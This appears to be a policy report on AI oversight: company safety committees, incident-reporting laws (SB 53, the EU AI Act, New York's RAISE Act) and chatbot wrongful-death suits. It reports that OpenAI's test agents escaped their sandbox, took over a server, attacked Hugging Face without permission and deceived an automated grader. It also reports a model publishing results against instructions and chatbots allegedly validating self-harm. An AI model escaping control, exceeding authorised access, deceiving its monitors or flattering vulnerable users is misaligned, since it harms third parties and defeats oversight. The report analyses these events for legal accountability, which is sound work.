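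The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged that current models posed little risk. Neither view directly addresses the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on internal governance, because Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", and that the company said in reply it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The September halt supports the claim about slowing down, but it is weaker evidence about culture, since a company can stop after a serious incident and still discourage staff from raising problems before one.

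In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who brought the case, had relied on Kolter's committee in the agreement on OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.

Employees who stay at OpenAI can report suspected breaches of its framework internally. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. This helps them check whether leaders followed the advice, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. Whistle-blower laws offer some protection to employees who take a concern outside the company.

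### When approval goes out of date

A committee that properly approves a system may still lose track of how people use it. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, gives the example of a company that adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them. The model is still approved and listed in the risk register, but its new use carries different legal risks. A tool meant to support decisions can also end up determining them if staff stop questioning its output. Erpenbach recommends that boards periodically check whether a system still has the role they approved, and reconsider the approval when the system gets a major update or is connected to other software.

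OpenAI released ChatGPT as a general assistant, and some people came to rely on it as a confidant without any single decision to make it one. A review of the next model's hacking abilities would not have revealed this change.

OpenAI's 2026 rules partly address the problem. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if a change in use, a new integration or a serious incident materially undermines the original reasoning. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. But it can skip that update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and in Erpenbach's example only the use changed. Some models also remain ChatGPT's default for less than six months.

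### What insiders can see

People inside a company can see an unreleased model, the arguments about it and the options that managers rejected. Outsiders usually learn about these only if the company tells them. For instance, the public learned of the Slack channel about ChatGPT's flattery only months later, from reporters.

Outside assessors now have more access, but they still can't see that kind of discussion. In November 2026 OpenAI named the first of the embedded evaluators it had promised: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objecting that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it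 expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

OpenAI still controls some of what Apollo Research can publish about it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They may publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can disclose any refusal to confirm. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood Research had in August, though an employee's warning could still remain private if no document supported it.

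Internal committees don't face those limits, but their members have more to lose from a delay. OpenAI's advisory group is made up of company leaders, and other leaders appoint them and can decline to reappoint them. Its board committee is more independent but relies heavily on management to tell it what needs attention. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, but the executives and staff who inform them usually do.

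OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete even if every member of these committees were independent, and no committee at one company can require the other to stop. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement could be difficult.

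## Incident-reporting laws tested against the Hugging Face breach

A law can require every large AI developer to report its failures, whereas a safety committee can bind only its own company. The EU has had such a law since August 2025, and California since January 2026. Neither clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. California officials said their law did not require a report, but that was before investigators had published relevant evidence.

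### What California requires

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, when it adds safeguards, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Companies choose the framework's content but break the law by not following it, which gives them a reason to promise little. They may also weaken the framework, as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

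The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking these rules, though neither allegation is an official finding. In February it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's September allegation that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models.

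Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

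A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue must report incidents but apparently faces no fine under the Act for failing to report them.

### The breach, clause by clause

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

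| Kind of incident | Harm needed | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
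| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Disputed |

The breach came closer to the second kind than the table suggests. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, so the breach fell short of the definition only in scale.

The fourth kind needs no injury but has three other conditions, the first of which is deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) considered the breach in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had hidden anything. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that some had disguised their actions, mostly in trials aimed at the automated grader. That grader was OpenAI's, so fooling it arguably counts as using deception against the developer's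 monitoring. OpenAI could reply that no attempt affected its logs, but the clause covers deception used "to subvert" monitoring, which doesn't obviously require success.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests meant to produce the deception. OpenAI's test was meant to produce hacking of assigned targets. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably meets the requirement that the deception occur outside such an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads too much into the text when it reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

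The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, and that a breach with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. But hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company without permission, which is fairly direct evidence of the risk the statute describes. Lawyers could argue about this at length because the statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

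The definition of a frontier model depends on computing power, so the main model can qualify even though OpenAI had never released it. The reporting form also includes a question specifically about internal use. A model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly exceeds the computing threshold.

### What officials have said and done

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His statement is the closest thing to an official finding, but it isn't a formal ruling, and a court could disagree. He also made it 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of deception. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the deception.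 The case for a report is now stronger than it was when Snow or the two lawyers considered it, although the condition on catastrophic risk might still not be met.

No filing about the breach under California's law is publicly known. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it is unclear whether that included a filing under this law. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the lack of a visible filing is weak evidence that none exists. From January 2027, Cal OES must send lawmakers an anonymised yearly summary of incident reports.

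California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the breach and then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes Bonta's November lawsuit as an attempt to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. Whether OpenAI missed a reporting deadline is a separate question.

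### When the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" the incident, which the statute does not define. The natural start date is 20 July, when OpenAI found that its models were connected to the breach. But if only the deception makes the incident reportable, OpenAI could argue that the period began when it learned of the deception, perhaps in August. A critic could argue for an earlier date, either the security alert of 27 June or the discovery of the server takeover on 5 July.

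The table applies several deadlines to those dates, assuming each event was reportable. The deadlines include New York's, the EU's and the 48 hours that advisers to California's governor have proposed.

| Clock starts | 48 hours (California proposal) | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (EU, cyberattacks) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 29 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | 7 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
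| 20 July | 22 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The theft from Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, before any deadline counted from 20 July would have passed, so a shorter deadline alone would have changed little. An earlier trigger might have mattered more. If the clock had started on 5 July, the 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its evaluations. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, the day OpenAI discovered the breach.

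Cal OES can't order a company to stop a model, so a report alone would not have prevented anything. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had been doing, and the leaders handling the incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk above $10^{25}$ training operations, as Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains, which is a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

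- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report:

| Type of harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
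| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies must report cyberattacks sooner than deaths, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

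The Code's wording on cyberattacks fits the Hugging Face breach much better than anything in California's law, because it requires neither injury nor deception. OpenAI could still argue that it didn't have to report the breach because the harm to property or privacy wasn't serious enough, since the Act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks. It could also argue that the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and that it never meant to release the main model. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU. Ansari cites research concluding that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how these duties would operate.

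These duties have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach, the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned the separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software.

### New York and the wording that lawmakers dropped

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the breach. It gives developers 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Arnold and Llerena, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A similar breach in 2027 would therefore raise the same legal questions in New York, and developers would have less time to answer them than in California.

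New York's legislature passed a broader version of RAISE in June 2025, before the governor negotiated amendments. That version covered a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, provided the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had similar wording. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach. The wording fits the breach better because it requires neither deception nor injury, but OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk.

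### Protection for whistle-blowers

California's law also protects staff who report danger, but mainly "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

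A responder who handled the June alert at OpenAI would probably have qualified, but a researcher who happened to notice the agents' message board in May might not have. Either would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that there was a catastrophic danger or that OpenAI was breaking the Act. A violation is hard to show if the Act didn't require a report. Other employees can rely on California's general whistle-blower law, but that law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and dangerous conduct may be legal.

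Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with directors at least quarterly. The breach began 14 days after the June alert, so a quarterly briefing could easily have come too late.

### Whether reporting is still voluntary

No US federal law required a report of an incident like this breach, and California's officials had said that their state's law did not either. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was therefore close to right about the United States when he said in early September that "reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary", as The Indian Express reported. The statement would be wrong about AI incidents in general, because California and the EU already required some reports.

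Subramanyam co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The Indian Express describes the bills as bipartisan proposals for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Neither has become law. President Donald Trump has favoured voluntary commitments, and CBS News reports that leaders of the largest AI companies signed some the week of Bonta's subpoena. Trump also signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override California's.

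### Near misses that would go unreported

The laws' definitions leave out many of the incidents that would be most useful as warnings. This conclusion comes from a plain reading of the laws, and no regulator has ruled on it.

| Incident | California, and New York from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet and share a message board (May 2026) | Probably not reportable | Not without serious harm |
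| Agents take over an OpenAI server (June 2026) | Doubtful | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A model in staff use publishes results against instructions (disclosed July 2026) | Only if it deceived OpenAI and showed a greater catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| Mythos 5 submits malicious code during a UK government test (July 2026) | Probably not, because its target was an outsider and not its developer | Probably not, because the attack failed |
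| ChatGPT flatters users and reinforces their anger (April 2025) | No | Only if it seriously harmed someone's health |

A separate California law may require a hacked company to disclose a data breach, KQED notes, but the company whose model did the hacking has no equivalent duty to tell the public.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to show injury or deception. But the quoted wording would not cover the June takeover of OpenAI's own server, which involved no third party, and it requires companies to monitor for incidents, not to report them.

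The governor's advisers went further in November, recommending more kinds of reportable incident, the 48-hour deadline, whistle-blower protection for contractors and former employees, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that these recommendations are not binding until lawmakers approve them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that two laws Newsom signed in September set standards for independent AI auditors. Those laws do not cover incident reporting.

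### Separating reports from blame

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to cover more near misses, and they suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. Aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the regulator may still record the violation. Airlines must still separately notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious incidents.

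California's law keeps incident reports out of public-records requests but doesn't stop anyone from using them in court. Cal OES can pass a report to other state agencies, and the attorney general can both receive reports and sue the companies that file them. A company that considers only money would therefore stay silent when

$$\Delta p \times L > q \times F$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much the report raises the company's chance of losing a lawsuit, $L$ is what it would then pay, $q$ is the chance that the state discovers the failure to report, and $F$ is the fine. Suppose a report adds 3 percentage points to the chance of paying $50 million. The expected cost is $1.5 million, more than the maximum fine for one violation even if the state were certain to find out. This calculation leaves out reputation and the risk of worse charges for concealment, which Cruise faced after its incomplete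 crash report.

Critics fear that protecting reports would shield negligence, and aviation is an imperfect comparison. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually on the aircraft and had a strong reason to avoid a crash. An AI company whose model attacks someone else's network bears much less of the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit may be one of its main reasons to be careful. If reporting the June alert had given OpenAI immunity, the company could have let the test continue and left Hugging Face to bear the losses.

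A narrower protection would avoid much of this problem. The law could keep a prompt and honest near-miss report out of court without protecting the facts described in it. Companies that conceal incidents or knowingly let a danger continue would lose that protection. Under such a law, Hugging Face could not have used OpenAI's report as evidence, but it could still have demanded the June alert and the server logs.

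## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths: what liability reaches and when

Incident-reporting laws rely on companies to report their own incidents, whereas anyone who has suffered harm can start a lawsuit. Since October 2024, families have sued Character.AI, and later OpenAI, in US courts over deaths that they blame partly on conversations with chatbots. One of the first cases led to an important ruling before the parties settled confidentially. No case over a death linked to ChatGPT had reached a publicly reported verdict by the end of November 2026, so most accounts of what the chatbots did are still allegations.

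### What a family has to prove

Most of the suits claim negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Negligence concerns the company's conduct. The family has to show that the company owed the user a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death.

A defective design claim is about the product, so the family doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless. In California, the family can argue that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. For the second argument, the family only has to show that the design contributed to the death, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

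To win a failure-to-warn claim, the family must show that the company knew, or should have known, about a danger that users would not recognise for themselves. The family must also show that a proper warning would have changed what happened.

All these claims require proof of causation, which is often the hardest part. Plaintiffs must show that the chatbot was more likely than not a cause of the death, though not necessarily the only one. But a suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a person's suicide.

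Statistics alone would rarely settle the question. If a product raises the rate of some harm from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the share of cases it caused is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100,000 users would have a severe mental health crisis anyway, and a chatbot's design raises that to 15. The design caused a third of the crises, but each of the 15 people would probably have had one without it, so a court relying only on these figures would reject every claim. The figures could support an individual claim only if the design more than doubled the risk. Families therefore depend heavily on chat transcripts, which show how the chatbot responded to a particular person.

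### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with fictional characters and imitations of celebrities. According to the lawsuit, he became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from family life and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024.

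His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She knew about the conversations, but the therapist's mistake shows how easily a family could miss a chatbot's possible role and never think of suing.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) proceed. As in the Workday case, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. The companies argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, and that the app was a service rather than a product. The distinction matters because products come under a well-developed body of liability law, which some would call "highly punitive", according to slides from George Mason University (2026).

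Judge Conway accepted that the companies could assert their users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. On negligence, she found it enough that the companies had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control.

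In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman disagrees with nearly all of this. He argues that strings of words are plainly speech, whoever the speaker is, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is much stronger for sycophancy, the fault in GPT-4o, than for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. OpenAI chose how much weight to give users' approval in training, which looks like a design decision, but sycophancy appears only in the words the model produces.

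Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot built by Character.AI's founders, citing its safety policies, and some of its employees had worried that users would read too much into a chatbot's words. Judge Conway considered this enough to infer, for the moment, that Google knew the later app was defective. Goldman pointed out that Google or Character.AI might have dealt with those concerns since then, and that the judge could not consider such evidence until later in the case.

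The case never reached that stage, as Character.AI and Google agreed to settle on 7 January 2026, 22 months after the boy's death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. The agreement was part of a wider settlement with families in several states. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

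### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies causing his death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

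Both sides can cite the same transcripts. A chatbot might recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful answers in between, so a jury would have to decide which mattered more. The misuse defence is weaker when a company knows that people in distress use its product, because it can then foresee such conversations even if its terms forbid them.

More suits followed in November 2025. In one, described in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Lawyers asked for one judge to handle eight cases. Five of them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four also rely on "negligence per se", the rule that breaking a safety law can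 itself count as carelessness.

On 3 February 2026, a judge granted the request to coordinate the lawsuits and added four newer cases. The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Adam Raine's father had opposed it. Coordination spares the courts from deciding the same questions 12 times and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings, but it can delay the case of a family that sued early.

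One of the coordinated cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whom her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed in August 2025 before taking his own life. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. His estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let that case continue alongside the state one, because proving that ChatGPT encouraged harm to others is different from proving it encouraged self-harm. Foreseeability is especially important in the Adams estate's case because the estate is suing over ChatGPT's effect on her son rather than on her.

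The main legal questions are still open. One is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings call it a service. A companion article, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), identifies two more questions, which concern the First Amendment and Section 230. Section 230 is a federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, so it seems a poor fit for a chatbot whose answers come from the company's own model.

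### The suits of autumn 2026

Families filed more cases in October. In one, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from essential medication, dismissed warning symptoms and advised her to hide the change from doctors. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found a low level of the medication. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that neither finding by itself makes OpenAI legally responsible. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations.

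Wan's parents use OpenAI's published rules as evidence. Those rules forbid the model to reproduce copyrighted text whatever a user asks, but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the parents' argument that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firmer limit. The comparison helps show that a safer design was possible, though it isn't conclusive, because copyrighted text may be easier to recognise than dangerous medical advice. The family would have had less evidence against a company with vaguer rules.

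The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died by suicide, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). If so, OpenAI had far more time to respond than in most of the incidents involving AI agents. His parents want damages and safeguards for minors. One of the groups representing them, Tech Justice Law (2026), filed two other suits over mental health harms at about the same time.

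| Case | Death | Lawsuit | Time from death to lawsuit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer (Garcia) | February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months | Settled in January 2026, terms undisclosed |
| Raine | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months | Coordinated; no reported verdict |
| Adams's estate | August 2025 | December 2025 | 4 months | Coordinated; no reported verdict |
| Soelberg's estate | August 2025 | December 2025 | 4 months | Proceeding in federal court |
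| Wan | February 2026 | October 2026 | 8 months | Newly filed |
| Habib | April 2026 | October 2026 | 6 months | Newly filed |

Families have sued fairly quickly, and most of the delay comes after they file. The Raine case was still unresolved more than 15 months after it began.

State governments may have an easier route, because a state that proves OpenAI misled customers may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

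These suits also cover harms in which no one died. The states cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California's November lawsuit goes further on the same issues. OpenAI could therefore face penalties under consumer-protection law for an incident that state officials said fell outside California's reporting law.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

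Juries have already decided similar claims about social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent for designing platforms that addicted a young woman when she was a minor, and awarded $6 million. It was the first case of its kind to reach trial. Snap and TikTok, which she had also sued, settled in January, TikTok hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026).

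On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Meta and Google a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the woman, regardless of content. She also rejected the companies' Section 230 defence, noting that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it expected an appeal court to overturn the ruling.

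The verdict helps chatbot plaintiffs less than it might seem to, because a jury can't separate a chatbot's flattery from its words as easily as it can separate endless scrolling from the posts that appear. But the company can't blame other users for the chatbot's words, because they come from its own product.

The number of cases matters more than the size of this award. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that more than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's state courts and 2,400 in federal court. If all 3,300 state cases ended with the same award, which is very unlikely, the total would be about $20 billion. In Newmexico, another jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about children's safety, which is similar to what the states now claim against OpenAI. Meta reached a broad settlement with state attorneys general in August.

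### What documents can reveal and settlements can hide

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A company writing a voluntary post-mortem chooses its own questions, but in discovery its opponent asks them, and a judge can penalise the company for refusing to answer.

A family suing over GPT-4o could demand evidence missing from OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, including the full results of the user trial, the messages in the Slack channel about flattery and testimony from the people who approved the release. The family could also ask whether anyone had estimated the danger to vulnerable users, which OpenAI was not obliged to address in its post-mortem.

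In the social media cases, this process uncovered internal research at Meta. Reuters reported in November 2025 that filings by US school districts described a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta had ended the research. The company said the study's method was flawed, which may be true, but outsiders could debate that once they knew the study existed.

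Discovery has limits. Judges can seal trade secrets and users' private conversations, and legal privilege may protect an investigation run by lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers can ask only for records that exist, so a company that expects to be sued has some reason not to write down its doubts.

A settlement usually stops the legal process. After the *Garcia* settlement, outsiders don't know what the companies paid, what their internal records showed or whether Google knew of a defect. The court never decided whether a chatbot's words are speech. Other companies learned that such a case can survive an early challenge, but not how much it might cost them.

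The family may still have good reasons to settle, since a trial is slow, uncertain and public. A settlement also does not erase what is already on the record. Before the settlement, Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate, criticising chatbots whose memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids", and attached court filings as exhibits.

### When liability makes firms careful enough

The economist Steven Shavell set out the conditions for liability to work in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Ideally, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will buy every safeguard that is worth its cost. In practice, the firm chooses its spending on care, $x$, to keep this total as low as possible:

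$$x + q\,p(x)\,\min(h, w)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the chance of harm given that spending, $h$ is the size of the harm, $w$ is the firm's assets and $q$ is the chance that a court holds the firm liable if harm occurs. The firm can't pay more than it owns, so its cost stops rising once $h$ exceeds $w$. Society bears the full harm, whether or not anyone sues, so its total cost is $x + p(x)h$.

Suppose a $4 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. It reduces expected harm by 8 percent of $100 million, or $8 million, so it is worth buying. But if $q$ is 0.4, the firm's expected payments fall by only $3.2 million, and a firm that considers only money won't buy it.

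| Harm | Firm's assets | Chance of liability | Society saves | Firm saves | Does the firm spend $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Over $100 million | 1 | $8 million | $8 million | Yes |
| $100 million | Over $100 million | 0.4 | $8 million | $3.2 million | No |
| $100 million | $40 million | 1 | $8 million | $3.2 million | No |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 0.4 | $80 million | $3.2 million | No |

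The harm in the last row is ten times larger than in the second, but the firm's incentive is the same because it would pay at most $100 million in either case. Even if the firm were certain to be held liable, a $10 million safeguard worth $80 million to society would save it only $8 million, so it would refuse the safeguard.

OpenAI and Google can afford the damages for individual deaths, so the main problem is a low $q$. Families may never find the conversations, or may be unable to prove causation. For many lesser harms, $q$ is close to zero. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defence-side article, cites a federal court ruling that dismissed addiction claims against a gambling company on the ground that New York's product liability law requires physical injury. Someone who lost their savings because a chatbot praised a hopeless business plan might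 face the same obstacle. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed what even a very rich company can pay.

Shavell also argued that liability has an advantage when the firm knows more about the risk than the regulator, because the firm can choose precautions that the regulator wouldn't think of. AI companies usually know their own models best. But a regulator that collects reports from every company could notice a danger that each of them has seen only once, and a small business that builds on another company's model may understand the risk poorly. Shavell concluded that society generally needs both liability and regulation.

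### Proposals to strengthen liability

**Strict liability** would make AI companies pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This raises $q$ because plaintiffs no longer have to prove carelessness. It also gives a company a reason to consider whether to release a product at all, whereas a negligence case mostly examines how carefully the company released it. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and a firm might still be unable to pay. Goldman worries about a related rule in *Garcia*, which might make companies that supply models liable for whatever others build with them. Those companies might stop licensing their models, leaving the market to a few large firms.

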